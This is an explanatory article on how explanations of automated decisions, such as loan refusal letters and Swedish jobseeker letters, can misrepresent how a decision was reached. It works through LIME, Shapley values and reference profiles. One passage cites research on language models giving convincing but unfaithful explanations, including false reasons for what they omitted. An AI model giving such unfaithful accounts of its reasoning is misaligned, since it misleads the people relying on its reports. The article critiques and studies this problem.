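# When the explanation of an automated decision misrepresents how the decision was reached

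## Automated decisions and the explanations that come with them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely settles, from data about that person. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, and public agencies use them to allocate benefits and services. The person often also gets an explanation, such as a letter with a list of reasons, a chart of factors, or a paragraph of prose. US lenders, for example, must give applicants they turn down the main reasons, usually in a letter called an adverse action notice. The explanation may come from different software than the decision, and nothing guarantees that the two match.

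### One refusal, from application to letter

In an invented case, Maria, a nurse, applies to an online lender for a $12,000 loan. The decision process includes everything that produces the lender's answer: the input data, the model's score, the threshold, the fixed rules and any human steps.

Maria's application form supplies her income and the date she started her current job, four months ago. A credit bureau supplies the rest: three years of credit history, no missed payments, and card balances at 82% of her limits. The 82% figure is out of date because Maria paid off a card last week. Someone can find that error later if the lender stores the values it used, with their source and date, but not if the next update overwrites them.

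A statistical model trained on past loans turns the inputs into a score, here an 11% probability that Maria will default. The software could also calculate then how much each input raised or lowered the score, and save the result with the model's version number. Lenders replace their models from time to time, so a later calculation could use a new model and explain that model's score instead of the one Maria received.

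The lender then applies a threshold, the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. This lender refuses anyone above 15%, so Maria passes. If it had lowered the threshold to 10% the week before, she would have failed with the same file. A letter explaining the decision can easily omit this kind of reason because it focuses on the applicant rather than the lender. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* (Berman, 2024) reports that the Swedish Public Employment Service kept adjusting its thresholds and left them out of its letters to jobseekers.

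The system next applies fixed rules, which people write by hand and which hold whatever the score. One of them blocks any loan above $10,000 to an applicant with less than six months in the current job. Maria meets both conditions, so her application is declined. The log entry would need to identify the rule, for example by its number, because the word "declined" alone would not preserve the reason. No employee looks at the file, but if one had influenced the decision, their reasons would have needed recording too.

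The last step is the letter. The lender's engineers wrote the letter software to read only the model's output, so it picks the two inputs that raised Maria's score the most and prints "card balances" and "length of credit history". Neither had anything to do with the refusal. The CFPB, the US federal consumer credit regulator, addresses this situation in *Comment for 1002.9*, which tells lenders to disclose the specific factor behind an automatic denial. A preset list of reasons can also leave out the real one at this step. In *The Swedish Public Employment Service is criticised for shortcomings*, Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsman objected to a system in which case officers had to pick one of eight preset justifications and could only add to it in free text.

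### The forms an explanation takes

Maria's letter is a list of principal reasons, the form that US lenders use, and it is short by design. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant, and lenders don't have to tell applicants how or why a factor counted against them.

A feature attribution gives a number for how much each factor raised or lowered the model's output. It does this by comparing the applicant with a reference profile, which can be a real or constructed person. Suppose the model gives a typical approved applicant an 8% probability of default. Maria's card balances add 4 percentage points, her short credit history adds 2 and her income subtracts 3, which brings her to 11%. These individual contributions would change with a different reference profile. They also differ from average importance, which is how much a factor matters to the model across a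 whole population. LIME and Shapley values are the best-known ways to calculate individual contributions.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to be different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the standard example of a lender telling an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change the result next time, and they argued that a counterfactual can do this without describing the model's inner workings. Usually several counterfactuals are true. For Maria, "if you had asked for $10,000" and "if you had been in your job for six months" are both accurate, but the loan amount is the only one of the two she can change today.

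Feature attributions and counterfactuals can give different information about a decision even when both are accurate. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, simulated a lender using real loan records from the company Lending Club, with a model that refused anyone above a 23% probability of default. For one refused applicant, they treated only the loan amount and income as open to change. The attribution, which they calculated for the decision itself, gave each factor a weight of 0.5, and a change in either one would have reversed the refusal. With a threshold 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have needed to change both, but the weights were still 0.5 each. The attribution therefore didn't show whether changing one factor would be enough, which an applicant would need to know when deciding what to do next.

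The remaining form is the written rationale, an explanation in ordinary prose. It may come from an official, a template or, more recently, a language model. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that the training of language models favours convincing explanations over accurate ones, and *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) documented models giving specific, false reasons for what they had left out of an answer.

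### Reading the model directly, or explaining it afterwards

Some models are simple enough for a person to follow how they reach a decision. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, gives the example of a decision tree for loans, a branching series of questions about income, employment and credit history. Anyone can trace an applicant's path through the tree, and that path explains the decision. Nobody can do this with a large neural network, so lenders use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision. Douglas points out that such methods only approximate the model's reasoning and are not guaranteed to be accurate or consistent.

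There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this distinction. First, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to check. Their example was attention, a component of language-processing networks. Researchers had treated its weights as showing directly what the network relied on, until later tests cast doubt on this. Second, even a readable rule can be left out of the explanation. The rule that stopped Maria was the most readable part of the process, a single line that any employee could have understood, but it was still missing from the letter.

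### Faithful, plausible and correct

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did in a given case. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers were conflating the two, and that this was dangerous. They describe a text generator that learns to explain a model's outputs by imitating explanations that people wrote. It learns to sound like a person explaining something, but nothing in its training makes its explanations match what the model did. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes it.

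Readers can't detect a misleading explanation by reading it carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation wouldn't need one. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human opinion kept out of tests of faithfulness. They also think an explanation should be judged by whether it is faithful enough for its use, rather than by a strict yes or no, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

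To judge whether an explanation misrepresents a decision, one first has to settle what the explanation asserts. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a bare list of factors can mean that the result depended on those factors, or that those factors alone were enough to produce it. A list can pass a test of one claim and fail a test of the other.

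Whether the decision was right is also a separate question. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility so that it depends neither on the model being correct nor on the explanation being faithful. Suppose Maria's card balances really had decided her case, and the letter gave them as the reason, with the 82% figure. The explanation would be faithful but the decision bad, because the figure was out of date, and the explanation would let her catch the mistake. Now suppose the lender rightly refuses another applicant who plainly can't afford the repayments, but the letter cites missed payments that never happened. The decision is good but the explanation is false, and he may spend months disputing the wrong thing. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes how convincing explanations lead people to follow flawed outputs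 and unfaithful ones lead them to distrust sound outputs.

An explanation can be useful without showing how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, even though the highlights would not show anything about how the system reached them.

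### Four ways an explanation can go wrong

The most obvious fault in an explanation is a false reason. Maria's letter would have given one if it had cited missed payments when her record showed none.

An explanation can also omit a decisive reason even if everything in it is true. A letter that cited Maria's four months in the job but not the size of the loan would do this, since she could have borrowed $10,000 the same day. Arithmetic alone can produce such an omission. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. It divides the gap between the applicant's score and an approved person's score among the factors, then selects those with the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together raise the score by 4 in log-odds (a scale for probabilities), but neither has any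 effect alone. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting the card use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the card figure was an error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

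Lenders can miss the reasons for a decision if they only test each factor separately. Shanklin and colleagues give the reverse case, in which a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad. If an applicant has both, fixing one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would identify neither as a reason. Which reason counts as decisive depends partly on what the notice is for.

Maria's actual letter leaves out the decisive rule too, but what it puts in the rule's place is a true reason for the wrong thing: it explains her score when she needed an explanation of the refusal. By the definition above, its two reasons are even faithful, because they describe accurately what the model did. The model just didn't decide her case. The same thing can happen with no fixed rules at all, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues showed with a small constructed example. Three factors, A₁, A₂ and A₃,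 each take the value 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the system acts when the score reaches 1:

score = A₁ + A₂ + 10·A₁·A₃ + 10·A₂·A₃

With all three present, the score is 22, and a standard attribution gives A₁, A₂ and A₃ weights of 6, 6 and 10. Without A₃, the score is still 2, comfortably above the threshold. When A₁ and A₂ are both absent, the score is 0 with or without A₃. A₃ never changes the decision, but anyone who read the weights as reasons for the decision would put A₃ first.

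The fourth fault is wording that can lead the reader to a false conclusion. If the letter read "in your case we took your income into account", Maria would probably conclude that she earned too little, even though her income had improved her score. Lists that only name factors carry some of this risk even when lenders follow the rules, because the CFPB lets lenders give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

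*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how people fill such gaps. The researchers interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an applicant who wanted a higher credit card limit. The participants generally read correctly what the explanations showed. When asked for something an explanation didn't contain, they usually didn't notice it was missing and supplied an assumption of their own. Four thought a factor's negative contribution showed which way to change it, which doesn't follow. Seven took the factors in a counterfactual explanation to be the most important ones in the original result. Seeing several kinds of explanation side by side didn't reliably correct these mistakes and sometimes reinforced them. Nine people are too few to establish how common such mistakes are, but they are easy to make. In a later online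 study with 316 participants, people got better at recognising unsupported conclusions when the system pointed out what the explanation could not support and then supplied an explanation that could.

Any of these faults can be accidental or deliberate. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, separate "pitfalls", harmful effects that nobody intended, from "dark patterns", which designers build to trick people. Their example of a pitfall comes from a study of robots that behaved identically but gave different explanations. One robot displayed only unlabelled numbers, which were its internal estimates of how good each possible action was. People with and without a background in AI took the numbers as a sign of intelligence, which the researchers had neither intended nor expected. Ehsan and Riedl note that someone who knows about a pitfall can create it on purpose.

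Someone may misrepresent how a decision was reached to hide the use of an attribute such as race or gender, or to protect a trade secret, according to *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2022). The paper also points out that the reported decision may itself be false. A bank employee who dislikes an applicant could refuse the loan, blame the model, and invent an explanation, whatever the model had recommended. Maria would get the same letter whether the engineers never thought about the fixed rules or the lender preferred to keep its rule about new jobs quiet.

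## A fixed factor ranking presented as personal reasons: letters to Swedish jobseekers

Maria's letter misled her because the software described her score and left out the rule that stopped her. A letter can also mislead by giving every reader the same main reason and presenting it as personal. The Swedish Public Employment Service began sending letters like this to jobseekers in 2020, and researchers have worked out in some detail how its software composed them.

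The fault is easiest to see in a model far simpler than the Swedish one. Suppose an agency scores each jobseeker's need for help by adding up points for three factors, all with a weight of 1:

score = unemployment duration + age + postal area

A factor's average importance depends on its weight and on how much people differ in it. If every jobseeker had the same number of points for age, age couldn't put one ahead of another, whatever its weight. Here the weights are equal, so average importance depends only on the spread, which is how far people typically are from the average. If the spread is 3 points for unemployment duration, 2 for age and 1 for postal area, then unemployment duration is the most important factor on average, followed by age and then postal area.

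Individual contributions depend on where one person stands. Take Erik, an invented jobseeker, and use the average jobseeker as the reference profile.

| Factor | Spread across all jobseekers | Erik's difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment duration | 3 | 0 |
| Age | 2 | 0.5 |
| Postal area | 1 | 2 |

Erik scores 2.5 points above average. His postal area accounts for 2 of those points, his age for 0.5 and his unemployment duration for none, so his ranking is the reverse of the population's. He is an extreme case, but milder versions are common. If the factors vary independently and are normally distributed, age moves the score more than unemployment duration does for about 37% of people. An agency that printed the population ranking in every letter would put those two factors in the wrong order for all of these people. The ranking is correct for jobseekers in general, but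 it is false for Erik when his letter introduces it with the words "in your case".

The Swedish letters listed four factors under those words. Only the first was the same for everyone. A separate method ranked the other three for each person, so the letters mixed a general reason with personal ones.

### How the tool reached its answer

In 2019 the Swedish government decided that the agency should develop a statistical tool to make its assessments more consistent and accurate. The agency started using it in 2020 for Prepare and Match, a scheme in which private providers give jobseekers training or guidance. The scheme started in 32 municipalities and had nearly 60,000 participants in December 2023, about a third of everyone in Swedish labour-market programmes (Lundin, Sibbmark and Söderström, *Rusta och matcha*, 2024). Jobseekers could turn down a place, but doing so could put their unemployment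 benefit at risk.

Access to the scheme depended on a two-stage calculation, which Alexander Berman reconstructed in *Too Far Away from the Job Market* from public reports and emails with the agency. The first stage was a neural network that used 26 variables about the person, such as age, gender, education and earlier unemployment, plus data on unemployment, income, education and citizenship in their postal area. The agency had trained it on 1.1 million profiles from a ten-year period, each describing one jobseeker at one moment. The network gave probabilities for 14 possible employment statuses. The tool calculated the jobseeker's "job chance" by adding two of these, the probability of having a permanent job within six months and the probability of having a fixed-term or part-time one.

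The network left out how long the person had currently been out of work, although this is the most predictive factor. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, compare this to predicting someone's risk of dementia without considering their age. At the second stage, a rule combined current unemployment duration with the job chance to give one of three outcomes. People with a high job chance and a short time out of work were "too near" the job market, and the agency expected them to manage with lighter help such as its digital services. Those with a low job chance and a long time out of work were "too far away", which meant further investigation and more intensive support. People in between were suitable for the scheme. In one published configuration, the tool recommended a place for someone with a 50% job chance and 500 days of unemployment.

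The agency, not the network, set the thresholds between these outcomes, taking into account its resources and how many people it wanted in the scheme. It also had the system randomly reverse some decisions close to a threshold to study the scheme's effect.

Caseworkers formally made each decision, but they were instructed in guidelines to follow the tool in most cases. According to Lundin and colleagues, caseworkers could, and fairly often did, keep someone out of the scheme when the tool recommended a place, but in practice they couldn't enrol someone the tool had rejected. Berman writes that exceptions went through a special working group. Some caseworkers were reluctant to request them because the group rarely approved them.

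### The letter

The letters carried the agency's logo and a caseworker's signature, but software wrote them by filling in a template with one slot for the outcome and another for a list of factors. The agency instructed caseworkers not to change the text. People who got a place received a letter by default, but those who didn't get a place received written reasons only if they asked.

In the example that Berman translates, the agency tells the jobseeker that it has used statistics to assess how near they are to the job market, and that a supervisor at one of the scheme's providers would help them best. It then lists four factors after the words "In your case": unemployment duration, unemployment history, city of residence and working time. The letter gives no values for these factors, so a jobseeker whose file had the wrong city in it couldn't discover the error from the letter.

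Berman contrasts this with a decision by another Swedish authority, the Social Insurance Agency, to reduce someone's sickness benefit. In its letter, the agency explained that the person had been working 24 hours a week, which was more than half time and therefore too much for the benefit they were getting. The person can check the hours and see where the limit was.

The agency coded the system to list unemployment duration first in every jobseeker's letter. It filled the remaining places using LIME, which builds a simplified model of the network around one person's file and uses it to estimate each factor's influence. Caseworkers saw a longer list of ten factors. Jobseekers could not tell from the letter's wording that the first factor was fixed and the others were calculated for them individually.

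### Where the letter departed from the decision

The letters always listed unemployment duration first, which was wrong whenever another factor mattered more. Berman expects this mainly for people who had been out of work for a long time. The effect of unemployment duration on the outcome shrank as the duration grew, so a few more months made little difference for someone who had already been unemployed for years, and the job chance affected the result more.

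The other factors on the list explained only part of the decision, because LIME was explaining the network, which produced only the job chance. But the letter presented these factors as having contributed to "the assessment", which most readers would take to mean the agency's whole judgement. This did little harm when the job chance and unemployment duration favoured the same decision, but when they favoured opposite decisions, the letter could present a factor's role as the reverse of what it was.

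Berman's example is a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has a job chance of 40%. The tool classes him as too near the job market for a place in the scheme. His age has lowered his job chance considerably. Without that effect it might have been, say, 55%, which would have put him even nearer to the job market. His age therefore counted towards a place, but his short unemployment counted more strongly against one. LIME finds that age had a large effect on his job chance, so age goes on the list. The letter now implies that his age helped to show that he was near the job market, when it counted against that conclusion. He could easily think that the agency had turned him down for being 50. Unemployment duration always comes first on the list, which happens to be correct in his case.

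LIME gives each factor a plus or minus sign, which the letter left out. Printing the sign would have helped the 50-year-old, but it wouldn't have solved the problem for everyone, because the scheme took people from the middle of the range of distances from the job market. Berman describes a 45-year-old who has been unemployed for a year and whom the tool classifies as suitable. Age and time unemployed might both point to a moderate distance, or one might point to a short distance and the other to a long one, so that they cancel out. The jobseeker can't tell which from a list of factor names, and may unknowingly settle on the wrong interpretation.

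The thresholds were missing from the letters, the agency's website and all the caseworker manuals that Berman and colleagues studied. A jobseeker turned down because a threshold had moved would learn only that they were too near the job market or too far from it.

Lundin and colleagues write that the agency changed the exact limits several times. In its final report to the government on the reform of its services (Arbetsförmedlingen 2023, in Swedish), the agency says that it adjusted the criteria for taking part, for example to handle rapid economic changes during the pandemic, and that more people with low job chances entered the scheme as a result. Some of them would presumably have been "too far away" under the earlier limits, with exactly the same file. IFAU's *Krom* (2021), an evaluation of the scheme's trial phase by a Swedish government research institute, gives a volume goal of 6,500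 participants in an average month of 2020, when the actual figure was just under 3,000.

The tool's accuracy figures point to the same influence. The agency counted the tool as correct if it classified someone as too near the job market and they had work six months later, or if it classified them as needing support and they didn't have work by then. By this measure the tool was correct 68% of the time. Classifying everyone as needing support would have been correct 82% of the time, since most registered jobseekers don't find work within six months. Berman and colleagues attribute the tool's lower figure partly to thresholds that reflected volume goals and budgets. For some people, then, being classified as "too near the job market" depended partly on how many places the agency meant to fill.

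The template also had no field for the random reversals. Someone who lost a place through a reversal would still have read that the reasons were their unemployment duration and three other factors, when none of these had decided the outcome.

The sentence about the supervisor also wrongly suggests that the agency had used statistics to work out whether this scheme would suit this person. The network only estimated whether people would find work, and it had no information about what the scheme might do for them. The agency itself assumed that people with a moderate need for support belonged in the scheme. Berman also points out that "how near you are to the job market" could refer to geography, and a list that includes "city of residence" makes that reading more likely.

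### How far the letter can be defended

The best defence of always listing unemployment duration first is that it entered every decision directly. It was one of only two quantities in the rule that produced the outcome, whereas age and education counted only through the job chance. Because the network didn't use current unemployment duration, LIME couldn't rank it. Without a fixed place, it would have been missing from the letters, even though it's the best single predictor of whether someone finds work. On this view, the agency was making up for a limitation of its explanation method, which was better than omitting the factor.

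That is a good argument for mentioning unemployment duration in every letter, but putting it first in every letter is harder to defend. As an invented example, suppose a jobseeker needs a job chance of at least 40% to get a place after 500 days of unemployment, and at least 46% after 1,000 days. The tool rejects two people who have each been unemployed for 1,000 days as too far from the job market, and both get letters that list unemployment duration first. One has a job chance of 45%. That would have got her a place at 500 days, so the length of her unemployment is a fair explanation for the rejection. The other has a job chance of 5%, which would have been too low at 500 days as well. He needs to know why his job chance is so low.

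Berman and colleagues compare a similar pair of jobseekers, with the same two job chances. The person at 45% is close to the threshold and may have grounds to ask for an exception, but neither the jobseeker nor the caseworker learns how close the decision was.

So the defence holds for her letter but not for his. It also doesn't justify the words "In your case", which a reader will take to mean that a person or a calculation compared the factors in their file and found that unemployment duration mattered most. No such comparison took place, and the software would have printed the same first factor whatever was in the file.

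The agency may have left some information out of the letters to avoid discouraging people with very low job chances, as Berman and colleagues suggest. When the researchers asked for access to the model, the agency refused because it wanted to prevent people from manipulating their data and to protect the system from attack. These are reasonable grounds for withholding the exact thresholds, and perhaps the job chance. They don't seem to justify concealing that there were thresholds, and they don't justify naming the wrong factors.

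Nobody has published a count of how many letters were wrong. Berman argues from the design of the system and the wording of the letters, which is enough to show that the letters could mislead and in what kinds of case. A count would require running the model on real files. The agency could have done this, since according to IFAU it kept the date, job chance and outcome of every assessment in the trial phase. Unemployment duration may well have mattered most for the majority of recipients, in which case the first reason in their letters was correct, but only by chance.

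### What caseworkers made of it

Berman and colleagues knew of no study that had asked jobseekers about their experience of the system. Researchers did talk to caseworkers, who saw ten factors instead of four and had to explain the outcome to jobseekers.

IFAU interviewed 14 caseworkers, one per office, by phone in autumn 2020, about six months after the first jobseekers entered the scheme. One of them said, in Berman and colleagues' translation, "One cannot really figure out why one got that decision." The same caseworker sometimes couldn't understand what had decided the outcome when the tool gave a no. IFAU cautions that the interviews can't show how common any view was. It thought its interviewees might be keener on the scheme than most caseworkers, because several of them had helped to introduce it.

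Berman and colleagues held 15 interviews in 2021 with managers, strategists and caseworkers. Some interviewees called the tool a "black box". One strategist said officials could try to explain which parameters went into the machine but couldn't explain why it had reached a particular decision. A caseworker felt that a lot was going on behind the scenes and that not everyone had access to the information.

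The agency seems to have noticed the problem. It gave caseworkers an internal document with examples of how the model worked, such as that a lower level of education puts a jobseeker somewhat further from the job market. Berman and colleagues infer that caseworkers hadn't found the list of factors sufficient. Unlike the list, the examples show whether a factor moves a jobseeker closer to the job market or further from it. But they describe general tendencies, so caseworkers couldn't use them to find out how the model had assessed a particular jobseeker.

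The confusion doesn't prove that the lists were false, since accurate explanations can baffle people too, but it fits Berman's analysis. A caseworker couldn't have worked out the 50-year-old's outcome from the listed factors, because age counted toward the opposite result and the thresholds weren't listed. IFAU describes the caseworker's task as checking that the system had the right information, considering whether there were special reasons to depart from its result, and informing the jobseeker. The confusion weakened this safeguard, because it's hard to judge whether an exception is justified without knowing what the result was based on.

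### The tool since April 2023

Berman's analysis and the earlier paper with de Fine Licht and Carlsson both concern the first version of the scheme, which the agency replaced in spring 2023. IFAU's *En effektutvärdering av arbetsförmedling med fristående leverantörer* (2024) describes the second version as much like the first, with small changes to what providers earn and must do. The statistical tool changed more than the scheme did.

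After several reviews found weaknesses in the old model, Arbetsförmedlingen introduced a new one in April 2023. The agency describes it as a survival model, which estimates how long it takes for something to happen, in this case for a jobseeker to find work. The model now includes the time a person has been registered with the agency as a variable. Berman and colleagues recommend the same change because they consider a job chance that ignores unemployment duration a confusing idea. In the agency's own tests, the new model performs better than the old one, and its estimates match real outcomes well both overall and for different groups, with a few small deviations.

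A method that ranks the new model's factors can rank registration time along with all the others, so the agency no longer has a technical reason to give it a fixed place in the letters. It is unclear whether the agency has stopped doing so. The Swedish Public Employment Service's current public description of the tool, *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match*, lists 16 kinds of data, including registration date, age, gender and municipality, but doesn't explain how the agency ranks them or which ones it would name to a jobseeker.

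The tool still uses thresholds. In its 2023 report, the agency describes a model that estimates a person's chance of finding a job and a set of thresholds that sorts people into groups. The public description lists the three possible outcomes but doesn't mention the thresholds. It no longer uses the phrase "too far away" and instead tells people in that group that they need in-depth support, which is kinder and closer to what the agency intends to do for them. It still uses "too close to the labour market" without explaining that the agency sets that threshold.

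The caseworker's role has changed as well, at least on paper. The report describes the tool's result as one part of the caseworker's overall assessment, which decides the case whether the tool's result is a yes or a no. In the first version, a refusal could come almost entirely from the tool, so an accurate account of the tool would have explained most of the refusal. If caseworkers use their new freedom, a letter that lists only the tool's factors will leave out the assessment that decided the case. The agency's guidance can't show how often caseworkers depart from the tool. The Parliamentary Ombudsmen have criticised the agency in several cases for not justifying its decisions well enough.

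## Ranking the factors behind one person's result

The Swedish agency fixed the first factor in its letters and used LIME to choose the others. An organisation that doesn't want a fixed factor has to calculate the whole ranking separately for each person. Two analysts can correctly calculate different rankings for the same person and the same model, because the ranking depends on which method they use, whom they compare the person with and how they group the data. The person usually isn't told about these choices.

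### LIME

To explain Maria's 11% probability of default, LIME would make thousands of altered copies of her file, for example with card balances at 75% or 90% of her limits instead of 82%. It would run each copy through the lender's model and record the score. It would then fit a formula to these scores, giving more weight to the copies most like her real file. Each factor counts for a fixed amount in the formula, and these amounts are the explanation, listed with the largest first.

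Each amount is a slope. It estimates how much the score would change if that factor moved slightly from its current value. (The software's default settings work a little differently. They sort each number into one of four bands, and the weight measures the effect of being in the applicant's band.)

A slope doesn't tell Maria how much of her 11% comes from her card balances. Suppose the model adds a flat 4 percentage points for anyone whose balances exceed half of their limits. If LIME's nearby copies all have balances between 70% and 95% of their limits, the model adds the 4 points to every copy, so LIME gives card balances a weight of zero. That weight is right for small changes, since paying her balances down to 75% wouldn't help her. But she would be wrong to conclude that her balances don't matter, because they account for 4 of her 11 percentage points.

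The formula is also only an approximation, and sometimes a poor one. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used LIME to explain a model's income predictions for 120 people in US census data. The typical formula reproduced just over half the variation in the model's output around the person, and a fifth of the formulas reproduced less than half. This is a particular problem for refusals. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, which sets out the Wells Fargo procedure described earlier, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out that a refused applicant and an approved one can be far apart, and that a straight-line formula may not fit well over that distance.

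### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players. In a credit model, the factors take the place of the players, and the calculation gives each factor a share of the difference between the applicant's score and a reference profile's score.

The calculation begins with the reference profile and switches its values to the applicant's, one factor at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. A factor's effect can depend on which factors have already switched, so the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average. For factor k out of K factors, the Shapley value is

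φₖ = Σ [ |S|! · (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ v(S with k) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of factors other than k, |S| is the number of factors in it, and the sum covers every possible S. v(S) is the score of a profile that has the applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference values for the rest. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before k.

Two factors can be ordered in only two ways. Suppose a refused applicant has a short credit history and high card use, and the reference profile has neither.

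| Profile | Probability of default |
|---|---|
| Reference profile | 10% |
| Short history only | 12% |
| High card use only | 13% |
| Both (the applicant) | 19% |

Credit history adds 2 percentage points if it switches first and 6 if it switches after card use, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. Card use adds 3 if it switches first and 7 if it switches second, so its value is 5. The two values add up to the 9-point difference between the applicant and the reference profile.

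Unlike LIME's weights, Shapley values always add up to the difference. But a longer credit history would lower this applicant's risk by 6 points, from 19% to 13%, even though the Shapley value for credit history is 4. A Shapley value is a share of a difference, averaged over mixed profiles that may not resemble the applicant or anyone else.

The number of profiles doubles with each extra factor. Nair and colleagues consider about 20 factors manageable, which means about a million profiles. SHAP, a popular set of methods for estimating Shapley values, avoids most of this work by sampling. It also usually replaces the single reference profile with a group of real people and averages the results.

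### Whom to compare the applicant with

Nair and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds between a refused applicant and a reference profile that the lender would approve. Any such profile works mathematically, but the choice of profile can change the reasons.

Omar is an invented applicant whose lender adds up risk points and refuses anyone with more than 36. The lender gives one point for each year a credit history falls short of 20 years, one point for every 5% of card limits in use, and two points for each recent credit inquiry (a request for someone's credit record, usually after they apply for credit). Omar has four years of history, uses 80% of his limits and has five recent inquiries, so he gets 42 points.

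His lender could compare him with an average applicant, who has ten years of history, 40% card use and three inquiries. It could instead use a strong applicant, with 20 years, 10% card use and no inquiries, or someone it only just approved, with five years, 70% card use and two inquiries. In a model that adds up points for each factor, a factor's Shapley value is the difference between his points and the comparison applicant's points for that factor.

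| Factor | Omar's points | Compared with average | Compared with strong | Compared with just approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 16 | 6 | 16 | 1 |
| Card use | 16 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| Inquiries | 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 18 | 40 | 9 |

The main reason is card use in the first comparison, credit history in the second and inquiries in the third. Nothing about Omar or the model has changed, and all three columns are correct.

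According to Nair and colleagues, a common practice is to use a reference profile with the best or nearly the best value for every factor. They suggest that a percentile such as the median may be more reasonable. They also consider the nearest point at which the applicant would have passed, which is the choice most favourable to the applicant. But the lender only estimates that point, and a reference that differs for every applicant is harder to explain to customers.

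Their own illustration uses a strong reference profile, with the 75th-percentile value for each factor and a 1.6% probability of default. The lender refuses anyone above 25%, and one of their simulated applicants is just over that limit, at 29.4%. In log-odds, this applicant is 3.24 above the reference profile but only 0.22 above the threshold. About 93% of the difference that the procedure divides up therefore lies between a barely acceptable score and an excellent one.

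This may well affect the order of the reasons. The procedure attributes 59% of the gap to the length of the applicant's credit history and 36% to credit inquiries, so the notice would list inquiries second. But the applicant's three inquiries in the past year contribute about 1.0, and the model's response to inquiries is nearly linear, so one fewer inquiry would probably have been enough for approval.

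Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the threshold, because a refusal notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and show where the application fell short. The official interpretation of the US rules is less strict. Its two examples of acceptable comparisons are with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants. These comparisons can produce different reasons, as Omar's table shows.

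Even a lender that compares refused applicants with people near the approval threshold has to decide which of those people to use. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, compared each of 2,000 simulated refused applicants with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching from random to similar people changed the leading reason for refusal in 32% of cases. Replacing the model with the true risks in the simulation changed it in only about 7%, so the choice of comparison group mattered far more than the model's errors.

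One applicant, picked as an extreme case, had a recent serious delinquency (a long-overdue payment) and used 53% of their card limit. The random group also used 53% on average, but only about half of them had any delinquency, so compared with them, the applicant's main reason was delinquency. Everyone in the similar group had a delinquency, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so card debt became the main reason. The second answer is probably more useful to someone who can pay down a card but can't undo a late payment, but it makes the delinquency look less important to the score than it was.

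The loan data that Fernández-Loría and colleagues used show the same effect. One refused applicant had asked for $28,000. When the researchers compared this with the average loan of $11,878, loan size had the largest weight in the refusal. They then compared it with an amount predicted from the applicant's other details, based on people the system would have approved. Compared with that amount, the loan was fairly ordinary, and the applicant's low income stood out more.

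### Effects that need two factors

Averaging over orders causes the omission described earlier, in which a refusal notice leaves out the most useful corrections. In that example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use add 4 to the log-odds only when both are present. Whichever switches first adds nothing and the other then adds 4, so each gets a Shapley value of 2. The notice therefore lists the delinquency (3) and the inquiries (2.5) instead.

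The applicant is 9.5 above the reference profile. Suppose the lender approves anyone up to 6 above it. Correcting only the card use would bring the applicant down to 5.5, which is enough for approval, and so would correcting only the credit history. Correcting only the delinquency would leave the applicant at 6.5, and correcting only the inquiries would leave them at 7. The notice lists the delinquency and the inquiries, so it omits both of the factors that would be enough to correct individually.

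In the reverse case, the penalty is 4 whether one factor is bad or both are. The first factor to switch adds 4 and the second adds nothing, so each again gets 2.

| | Penalty needs both factors | Either factor triggers the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of credit history | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of card use | 2 | 2 |
| Reduction from correcting one of them | 4 | 0 |
| Reduction from correcting both | 4 | 4 |

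The Shapley values are identical in both situations, even though an applicant needs to fix only one thing in the first and two in the second. The lender would have to test corrections in combination, because testing them one at a time would miss both factors in the second situation.

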